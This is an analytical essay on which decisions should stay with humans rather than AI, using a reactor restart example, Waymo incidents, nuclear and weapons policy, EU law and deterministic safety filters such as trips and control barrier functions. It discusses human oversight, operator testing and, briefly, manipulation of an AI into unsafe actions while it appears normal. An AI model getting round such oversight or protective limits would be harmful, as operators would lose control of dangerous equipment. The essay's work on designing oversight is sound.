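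Waymo's record on city streets does not show whether its cars are safe on freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that three Waymo taxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that such incursions had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Nobody was hurt, but three cars making the same mistake in the same place is the kind of failure one would expect from shared software.

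Repairs also need new evidence that they work. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that regulators are investigating whether a software update stopped the cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, although the company says it has received no citations since March 2026.

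The lack-of-evidence argument is now much weaker for driving on surface streets in these cities. It still applies to freeways, and even more strongly to the reactor, where serious errors are too rare to count and nobody has measured the human error rate.

### Irreversibility

1. Some decisions can cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Waiting before such a decision keeps the options open while new information arrives.
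3. Requiring human approval ensures that the plant waits.
4. So a person should approve such decisions.

Suppose the reactor has tripped and there is a 1% chance that a coolant pipe is blocked. Restarting with a blocked pipe would cause a $100 million explosion. An inspection takes six hours, costs $300,000 in lost production and finds 90% of blockages. The expected costs, leaving out repairs, are:

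- restart now: 1% × $100 million = $1 million;
- inspect first: $300,000 + 0.1% × $100 million = $400,000.

Inspecting is clearly better. If the chance of a blockage were only 0.2%, an immediate restart would have the lower expected cost, at $200,000 compared with $320,000 with an inspection. The two options break even at about 0.33%, but few engineers would trust an estimate to distinguish 0.2% from 0.4%.

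The benefit in this example comes from the inspection. If the operators wait six hours without inspecting anything, they lose $300,000 and learn nothing about the pipe. Premise 2 therefore holds only when waiting provides information that could change the decision.

Premise 3 is weaker still. Engineers can program an AI to hold the feed at zero until an inspector reports, while an operator under pressure to resume production may restart immediately. This is a good argument for waiting, but it supports human approval only if the person adds something, such as a look at the pipe or a judgement independent of the AI's sensors.

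The main objection is that **delay can also do irreversible harm**. A patient may die while a hospital waits for a manager to approve starting its emergency generator. Delaying driverless cars could do harm on a larger scale. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. If cities had kept the cars off the road until the evidence was conclusive, the delay might have left some people with permanent injuries.

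The estimate probably overstates the benefit, because robotaxis drive some empty miles that would not have been added if passengers had driven themselves. But the objection still holds against any general rule in favour of waiting. Waiting is cautious only when the existing arrangement is fairly safe, as when the reactor is idle.

The decision to delegate can itself be hard to reverse. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so embedded in an institution that removing it would cripple the institution. If the AI ran the reactor for ten years, for example, the operators might no longer know how to run it by hand. The plant could preserve their skills through regular practice, but this costs money and becomes harder to justify the better the AI performs.

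### Accountability

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, a person should be answerable for it.
2. People are answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control the particular choices of a machine that learns.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is answerable.
5. So people should not delegate consequential decisions to it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the core of this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With a conventional machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A machine that learns may follow rules that neither of them wrote or could have predicted. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

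Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and looked for someone to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose its own targets, and the commander did not choose to attack these soldiers. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

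Critics object that **the people who build and deploy the system can be held responsible for its decisions**. Someone who knowingly keeps a dangerous dog is responsible if it bites a child, even if they could not foresee that particular bite, because they accepted the general risk. The reactor's owners can likewise foresee that an AI with access to the feed valve will sometimes choose badly. Premise 2 is therefore too strict, because foreseeing the general risk is often enough to make someone responsible.

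Being answerable can also mean owing compensation, having to explain one's actions, or deserving blame. If the AI causes an explosion, a court can make the owners pay compensation without proof that they did anything wrong, and investigators can require the engineers to explain how they tested the system. Blame is harder to assign, and perhaps nobody deserves it if everyone acted carefully and the error was unforeseeable. People accept this when a properly inspected weld fails, without concluding that plants should stop using welds.

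Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that a weld does not choose anything, whereas an AI selects an action, and a person who made the same choice might deserve blame. How much the gap matters depends on the setting. Sparrow argues that soldiers are owed a human who takes responsibility for the decision to kill them. After an industrial accident, victims may be satisfied with compensation, an honest explanation and changes that prevent a repetition, none of which requires a guilty individual.

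Waymo's dealings with regulators support the objection. Nobody at the company chose to send taxis into a construction zone, yet California restricted the company's operations and made it responsible for showing that its cars can drive safely there. Assigning responsibility is harder when several firms supply parts of a system, or when nobody decided to put the AI in control. Adding a human approver does not always solve the problem, because operators sometimes get blamed for failures they could not prevent.

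So premise 4 is false in general, but it can become true of a badly organised plant. The remedy is to name, before the AI starts work, the person who accepts the risk, and to make sure the owners can pay for any harm.

### Value judgements

1. Some decisions depend on what people value as well as on the facts.
2. People should make those value judgements themselves.
3. An AI that makes the decision also makes the value judgement.
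4. So people should make such decisions.

Weizenbaum is an early source for premise 2. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. He came to believe that computers should not do certain tasks even if they could. In his view, judgement comes from living a human life, and calculation cannot replace it.

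Weizenbaum argued in part that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. That claim is harder to defend now that language models can discuss moral problems in detail, although people still dispute whether the models understand these problems as humans do. His claim that ability does not settle who ought to decide has held up better. John Danaher developed a political version of this idea in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), warning that public decisions may lose legitimacy if citizens cannot understand or take part in how officials make them.

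Choosing which measure an AI should minimise can involve a judgement about fairness that better forecasts cannot settle. Suppose a grid operator facing a power shortage can cut off 1,000 homes for four hours or 4,000 homes for one hour. Both plans leave homes without power for a total of 4,000 home-hours. An AI that minimises total home-hours will treat the plans as equal, while an AI that minimises the longest cut will choose the second.

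Premise 3 is therefore only partly true. If people choose the measure and the AI applies it, people still make much of the value judgement, as grid operators do when they set the order of cuts in advance. But a measure chosen for ordinary evenings may leave out something important in a heatwave, such as elderly people living alone on high floors, and the AI will still apply it.

One objection to premise 2 is that **those affected may care more about outcomes than about who decides**. A patient on a home ventilator, for example, may prefer whoever is more likely to keep the power on, even if that is a machine. There is some evidence that many people also care who decides. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, found that participants disliked machines making moral decisions even when the outcomes were good, and objected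 less when the machine only gave advice. But participants were judging hypothetical cases before modern AI assistants existed, so attitudes may have changed or may differ in a real blackout.

The objection also leaves people with a decision to make, because weighing outcomes against who decides is a value judgement too. If the residents of a district understand the alternatives and vote to let an AI allocate power cuts, they have exercised their judgement by delegating. The argument is therefore strongest against officials or companies that delegate such decisions without asking the people affected.

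### Which arguments lapse

The lack-of-evidence argument no longer applies once a system is shown to be reliable, because it only supports keeping decisions from AI until better evidence exists. Reliability must be shown separately for each type of decision and range of conditions, and a major software update can make the argument apply again.

An AI's proven record is weaker evidence that it will withstand deliberate attacks, because ordinary trials sample the conditions a plant normally meets, while an attacker looks for the rare inputs that make the AI fail. Koelemij (2026), an industrial risk consultant, warns in the opinion piece *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that someone could manipulate an AI into making unsafe decisions while it still appeared to work normally. Koelemij concludes that protective functions should always stay outside the AI's authority,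 because anyone or anything in control can eventually be wrong. That reasoning applies equally to people, so it supports keeping separate protection but does not show that a person should approve every decision.

A reliable AI would only partly answer the irreversibility argument. If it could use the measurements it already had to lower the chance of an undetected blockage to 0.1%, the six-hour inspection would cost more than it saved. But waiting would still make sense when important information had yet to arrive. Taking a decision back from the AI would also still be difficult, and might become harder as the plant came to depend on it.

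The arguments from accountability and value judgements apply however reliable AI becomes. Even a very reliable AI will occasionally cause harm for which someone must answer, and perfect forecasts would not settle who should lose power during a shortage. But these arguments do not always rule out delegation, because owners can accept responsibility in advance and the people affected can agree to let an AI decide.

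With strong enough evidence, then, the plant could let the AI restart the reactor after a trip, provided that a named person had accepted the risk. But people should still set the temperature limit, because it affects how much risk workers and neighbours bear. Engineers can calculate when the vessel is likely to burst, and an AI may eventually do so better, but that calculation doesn't settle how much extra risk is justified by the extra production a higher limit allows.

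## Decisions that laws and official guidance already reserve for people

Governments and standards bodies already have some rules on which decisions belong to people and which to machines. Few of these rules require a person to make the decision, and most require only that someone can watch the system and step in. The rules range from binding law to advice that a plant may ignore.

### Guidance for industrial plants

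The text closest to the reactor example is the December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partner agencies. It warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions on its own and can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. The agencies therefore say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

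This advice reserves the choice of action for people, though a language model may still gather information and propose an action. The guidance is more lenient about other decisions. It asks owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but does not tell them to prohibit it. Where an AI rewrites control logic, owners should add points where a person intervenes, for example when a separate sensor disagrees or a reading passes a safety threshold. They should also set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation.

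The agencies define safety as physical safety, but they do not say which decisions count as safety decisions. Closing a shut-off valve in an emergency clearly counts. Raising the reactor's feed by 5% looks like a production decision when the vessel is at 140 °C, but at 168 °C it is arguably a safety decision, because a bad command leaves no time for a correction. It is also unclear whether the advice on safety decisions applies to AI other than language models, such as a reinforcement-learning controller like the one at Fadhili. The warning about reliability covers AI in general, but the sentence about safety decisions names only language models, as an example.

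This guidance is voluntary, and the document states that it overrides no existing legal duty. If the owners ignore it and an accident follows, a court or regulator might still ask why.

### Nuclear weapons

The most widely supported restriction concerns the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, including both the choice and its authorisation. The statement is a political commitment that does not define control or provide a means of verification. It also does not cover the steps before the decision, so a president could still decide on the basis of false information if an AI wrongly reported incoming missiles.

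In December 2024, the US Congress declared in section 1638 of its annual defence act that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Under this principle, a person must act after the president has made the decision. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also says that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the section as enacted, but under a title that begins "Sense of Congress". The section is a statement of policy about what "should" happen and does not forbid any particular system.

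A stricter rule is pending in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, an AI could recommend what to strike as long as a person decided whether to launch. In mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill, and its prospects were uncertain because control of both chambers was about to change.

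The UN General Assembly went further in late 2025 and demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. That wording covers both the launch decision and the systems that carry warnings and orders. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them.

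Their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to make launch decisions, since the United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing those decisions. But the vote shows that states that agree on the principle still disagree on a text, and the resolution does not bind even the states that supported it.

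### Lethal force

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. A person still activates the weapon, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that this person may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. The person accepts a whole class of attacks in advance, much as the robot operator in Greene's example accepts a whole class of footsteps.

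US policy on autonomous weapons is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association observes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve every target, though many people read it that way. It reserves approval of certain autonomous weapons for senior officials, who must review them before development and again before the armed forces receive them, but it leaves open how much judgment a person must exercise over each attack. The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it.

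There are signs that it may do so. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The document contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. On the scale that Parasuraman and his co-authors used, this is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6 or higher. The person would no longer authorise actions and could at most veto them. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

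The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns future practice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same story. That period ended in September, and no reissued directive appears to be public.

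The Senate committee's draft would put much of the existing policy into law, in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, on which the committee based most of its text, would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). Both texts would require human supervision, but neither would require a person to approve each strike. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

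In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to set stricter limits by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and argued that a private company should not dictate military decisions. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

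Anthropic said it restricted weapons use because current models are not reliable enough. This is the lack-of-evidence argument, so the restriction could lapse if the models improved. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. If the Pentagon buys a model from another company on different terms, Anthropic's refusal does not affect how the armed forces use that model.

International negotiators have not yet agreed on a special rule for lethal autonomous weapons. In Geneva in November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols covering weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,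 called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that a single state can block a new rule because the convention works by consensus. The month before, in a General Assembly committee where a majority is enough, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

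The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting all others. This would reserve the choice of a human target for a human. Existing humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon, already requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties govern the conduct of an attack but do not explicitly require a human to choose the target.

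### European law on AI and machinery

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to military systems. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
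- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These powers let people supervise the system and veto its decisions, but the system may choose and act without approval as long as someone can intervene. Article 14 goes further in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require similar human authorisation for power networks or water supplies.

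The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe these components as protecting the infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to work, and give water pressure monitoring as an example. An AI that runs a water network's pumps would not fit that description. It could still fit the Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, which also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, since a mistake in running the pumps could do that. Plant engineers distinguish quite sharply between ordinary control and protection, but the boundary is much less clear in this law.

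Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list. The reactor's AI could still count as high-risk in another way, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that an outside body has to assess. Otherwise, the plant could let the AI control the feed without any duty under Article 14.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that break the rules once they apply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

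The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to distinguishing between entering a safe state and leaving one. In general, a machine may start, or restart after a stop for any reason, only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. Releasing an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. The previous machinery directive already contained these rules, which were meant more to protect a worker with a hand in the mechanism than to address AI.

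A wide exception allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without a person if this creates no hazardous situation. The manufacturer must therefore judge beforehand when a restart is safe, which is easier for a conveyor belt than for a reactor with an unexplained fault.

The regulation also requires the control system of a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. If machine learning performs a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify the product on its own and needs an assessment by an independent body. An autonomous mobile machine also needs a function that lets a human supervisor receive information and stop the machine remotely.

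### California's approval rule

SB 833, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would require human oversight when state agencies use AI in critical infrastructure they operate or oversee. A person would have to monitor the system in real time and, subject to exceptions, approve any plan or action it proposed before it was carried out. As a bill, it imposes no duty on anyone.

The word "any" makes the rule hard to follow. If the reactor's AI adjusts the feed 100 times a day, an operator would have to approve a change about every 14 minutes. A controller that corrects a valve every second would produce 86,400 requests a day, too many for anyone to examine. An agency could instead ask for approval of an hourly plan and let the AI make small corrections within it, but whether that complied with the rule would depend on what counts as a plan or an action. A narrower rule covering restarts and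 disabled safeguards would require approval for far fewer decisions, and a larger share of them would matter.

### Technical standards

Engineers who build protective systems work mainly from technical standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the two international standards organisations published in 2024, deals with AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard. It separates three uses of AI:

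1. **AI inside a safety function.** A neural network in the reactor's external controller decides when to start emergency cooling.
2. **AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI.** The AI sets the feed, and the hard-wired trip stops it at a fixed temperature.
3. **AI as a tool for designing safety functions.** An AI writes the program for the external controller, and engineers check the program before they install it.

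Each use requires different evidence. In the first, a mistake by the AI can disable the protection. In the second, the AI can be much less reliable, provided that the separate protection works and covers the hazards the AI can create. In the third, an error that the reviewers miss will stay in the protective program for years, even though no AI runs in the finished plant.

The document is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It also doesn't reserve any decisions for people. It describes separating the AI from the safety function, and a plant could follow the second pattern with nobody in the control room. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements. The standards organisations planned three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples, and were still drafting them in 2025. Even when finished, the specification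 would bind a plant only if a law, regulator or contract required it. CISA warned in December 2025 that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

### Reserved decisions and required oversight

| Rule | What it keeps for people | Does it bind? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Choosing, in undefined "safety decisions" | No | Available since December 2025 |
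| US–China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Politically only | Made in November 2024 |
| US defence act, section 1638 | Human action in executing a president's nuclear decision | Enacted policy without a specific ban | In force |
| Senate defence draft | The decision to launch or detonate | It would bind the Pentagon | Not passed by mid-November |
| UN nuclear resolution | Control and oversight of command systems | No | Adopted in late 2025 |
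| Directive 3000.09 | Review of weapon types, "appropriate" judgement over force | Inside the Pentagon | Update ordered in June |
| Conventional weapons talks | Nothing specific yet | No | Two more years of work |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervising and vetoing | Yes | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Starting and restarting, with an exception | Yes | Applies from January 2027 |
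| California's SB 833 | Authorising each action | It would bind state agencies | Proposal |

The rules that most clearly reserve a decision for people are mostly voluntary or unfinished, while the binding ones mostly require supervision. The machinery rule on restarting is an exception, and it may have lasted because it names a specific, observable act. An inspector can check whether a machine starts without anyone touching the control much more easily than whether an officer exercised an "appropriate" level of judgement.

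A rule that reserves a decision for people can also let an official waive it. The US Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches and seizures. A revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the list of prohibited uses, if other laws and government-wide policy allow it. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* says the officer must consult others and document the reasons. The word "solely" is another weakness, because an agency might comply by having a person glance at the output and agree.

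Nearly all of these texts omit how much time a person must have to respond. A button that starts the reactor's emergency cooling leaves the operator 45 seconds to respond at 150 °C but can come too late at 168 °C, and a checklist would record it as present in both cases. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could reasonably reject a button that comes too late, but the article sets no minimum time to respond.

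### Oversight without a test

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded, from research on how people use algorithmic advice, that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make a faulty system appear safe and shift blame to the person using it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

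The gap matters because "human in the loop" can describe very different levels of protection. Suppose the reactor's AI makes one dangerous proposal every 100 days. If the operator catches 90% of them, one will get through every 1,000 days on average. If the operator catches only 20%, one will get through every 125 days. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that only required human approval.

A basic test of the operator would take far fewer trials than the tens of thousands needed to test the AI itself. The plant could slip dangerous proposals into a realistic simulation and count how many the operator rejects. If the operator rejects 29 in a row, the plant can be 95% confident that the operator catches more than 90% of proposals of that kind, because someone who caught only 90% would have just under a 5% chance of rejecting all 29 (0.9^29). TheTEST would also need to include sound proposals,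 because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would pass.

Such a test has limits. Operators who know they are being tested may pay more attention than they would on a quiet night shift, and engineers can only insert errors they have thought of. Still, none of the rules in the table sets a catch rate or requires such a test. The Senate draft comes closest. It would have the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and it would create a register of failures and near misses. But the office would mainly test the weapons, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

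## Deterministic safety rules

A deterministic safety rule is a fixed condition on measured quantities that always gives the same result for the same measurements. For the reactor, a temperature trip might stop the feed and start emergency cooling whenever the temperature reads 166 °C or more. The trip responds the same way at any hour, whereas a tired operator on a night shift may approve a dangerous proposal that they would have rejected in a test.

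### Four properties of a rule

A rule can be deterministic without being easy to understand or correct, and it can have either of those properties without being deterministic. People often call a rule deterministic when they mean that it is easy to understand or that it is correct.

- A rule is deterministic if the same measurements always produce the same verdict.
- It is simple if a person can read all of it and work out the verdict by hand.
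- It is verifiable if engineers can establish that it meets its specification for every possible input.
- It is correct if meeting that specification really keeps people and equipment safe.

| Example | Deterministic | Simple | Verifiable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip at 166 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the plant data are right |
| Trip that engineers specified at 186 °C by mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
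| Instruction to stop the feed "if it looks too hot" | No | Yes | No | Depends on the operator |
| List of 100,000 permitted valve settings | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the list |
| Language model with all randomness removed | Yes | No | No | Unknown |

The language model is the hardest of these cases. It builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally picks each one at random, weighted by probability. Developers can make it always pick the most probable token by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Even then, commercial services give varying answers to the same question.

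Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. The resulting small difference may change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Fixing the random-number generator's starting value does not prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, it only controls the sampling.

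The lab fixed this by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. A forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers before the change and a single answer after it, though the model ran more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as an engineering problem that can be solved.

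A language model can be deterministic and still be unsuitable as a safety rule. Determinism lets investigators replay a decision after an accident, but it is little help in predicting how the model will answer the next prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens, and changing one word may change the answer. Nobody has specified the correct answer to each prompt. Zheng and colleagues identify both scale and specification as obstacles to formally verifying large models.

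### Limits, interlocks and trips

Fixed rules in industrial plants mostly take three forms. A limit keeps a command within a range. If the limit is 100 kg of feed a minute and the reactor's AI requests 120, the valve delivers 100. An interlock can keep the feed valve shut unless the coolant pump is running. A trip moves the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and usually holds it there until someone resets it.

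Engineers calculate a trip's threshold by working backwards from the point of danger. The reactor must stay below 180 °C and can gain 12 °C before emergency cooling takes effect, so cooling has to start by 168 °C. If the sensor may read up to 2 °C too low, the threshold falls to 166 °C.

This threshold assumes the fastest possible heating. A reactor that is warming at only 0.1 °C a second will gain just 3 °C in the 30 seconds before the cooling works, so stopping it at 166 °C seems wasteful. The engineers could include the measured heating rate r in the rule and trip the reactor when

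T + 30·r ≥ 178

where T is the temperature reading. At the maximum rate of 0.4 °C a second, this still gives a threshold of 166 °C, but at 0.1 °C a second it allows 175 °C. The extra production depends on the heating rate staying the same for 30 seconds. If the rate jumps to 0.4 °C a second just after the reactor reaches 175 °C, the temperature will climb to 187 °C. A rule that predicts what will happen is only as safe as the worst case it allows for.

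### A rule that looks ahead

Vehicles need rules of this kind because they cannot stop at once. A vehicle may move at speed v only if the free distance d ahead of it satisfies

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the stopping distance worked out earlier for the warehouse robot, without its extra margin. Here t is the reaction time and b is the braking deceleration. With t = 0.2 s and b = 1 m/s², the stopping distance at 2 m/s is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 m.

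If only 1.5 m is free, the rule can do more than refuse the command. Solving the formula for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = −b·t + √(b²t² + 2bd) = −0.2 + √3.04 ≈ 1.54 m/s

The rule therefore cuts the speed to about 1.54 m/s. If it runs many times a second as the vehicle approaches a wall, the permitted speed falls smoothly to zero.

The calculation assumes that the free distance shrinks only because the vehicle is moving. Suppose a person steps out 1.5 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s. The vehicle covers 0.4 m before it reacts, brakes over the remaining 1.1 m, and hits the person at about 1.3 m/s. To prevent this, engineers have to count space as free only if nobody could enter it in time, for instance by treating a blind corner as occupied. The vehicle will then have to slow down at every corner.

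### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions apply the same idea to machines with more complicated movements, such as walking robots and drones. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that a command must meet, which in short form is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
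- u is the command, such as an acceleration.
- h(x) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the set of safe states, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes under that command.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and it determines how fast the margin may shrink.

The margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it must not shrink at all. If a gust of wind pushes a drone slightly outside the safe set, h becomes negative and the rule requires it to increase again. Under some mathematical conditions, a machine that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the rule will stay there, if the model of its motion is accurate.

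For the vehicle, the margin is the free distance minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v·t − v²/(2b)

The AI commands an acceleration a. The free distance shrinks at speed v, and accelerating also lengthens the stopping distance, so ḣ = −v − (t + v/b)·a. If α(h) is a constant k times h, the condition becomes

a ≤ (k·h − v) / (t + v/b)

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s with 1.5 m free, so its margin is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.8 m. With k = 2 per second, it may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². If the AI commands 0.3 m/s², the rule passes the command unchanged, and if it commands 0.8, the rule reduces it to 0.5. With k = 0.5 per second, the limit becomes −0.5 m/s², so the vehicle must already brake. A smaller k makes the rule act earlier and leaves more room. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers industrial users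 a similar single setting for how strongly a filter intervenes.

A robot arm has several motors, so many different commands may satisfy the condition. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter sends the safe command closest to u_AI, the command the AI proposed, so it leaves safe proposals unchanged and alters unsafe ones only as much as the condition requires. This makes the filter less disruptive than a trip, which stops the whole process.

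The command must be able to affect the rate of change of the margin, h, immediately. If h were only the distance to the wall, its rate of change would be −v, which acceleration cannot change instantly, so the vehicle's margin includes speed as well as distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the general form of the requirement.

Sometimes no permitted command meets the safety condition. On a wet floor, the vehicle might brake at only 0.5 m/s² instead of the 1 m/s² in its formula. At 1 m/s and with no margin left, the condition requires braking at 0.83 m/s², which the vehicle cannot achieve. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for such conflicts in advance, but only for systems whose equations are linear.

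Finding a valid h for a complicated machine with limited motors is still an open problem, according to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They add that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out the motors, and that the optimisation may not finish in time. They therefore prefer to switch to a separate, verified controller.

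### The case for fixed rules

Engineers can test a small rule on every possible input. Suppose the reactor's trip program reads the temperature as one of 4,096 values. A computer can try them all almost instantly and confirm that every reading of 166 °C or more stops the feed. If the program also reads the heating rate, there are about 17 million combinations, and checking them takes 17 seconds at a million checks a second. With three such inputs the check takes 19 hours, and with four it takes almost nine years. Beyond that point engineers need a mathematical proof, which is a strong practical reason to keep safety rules small.

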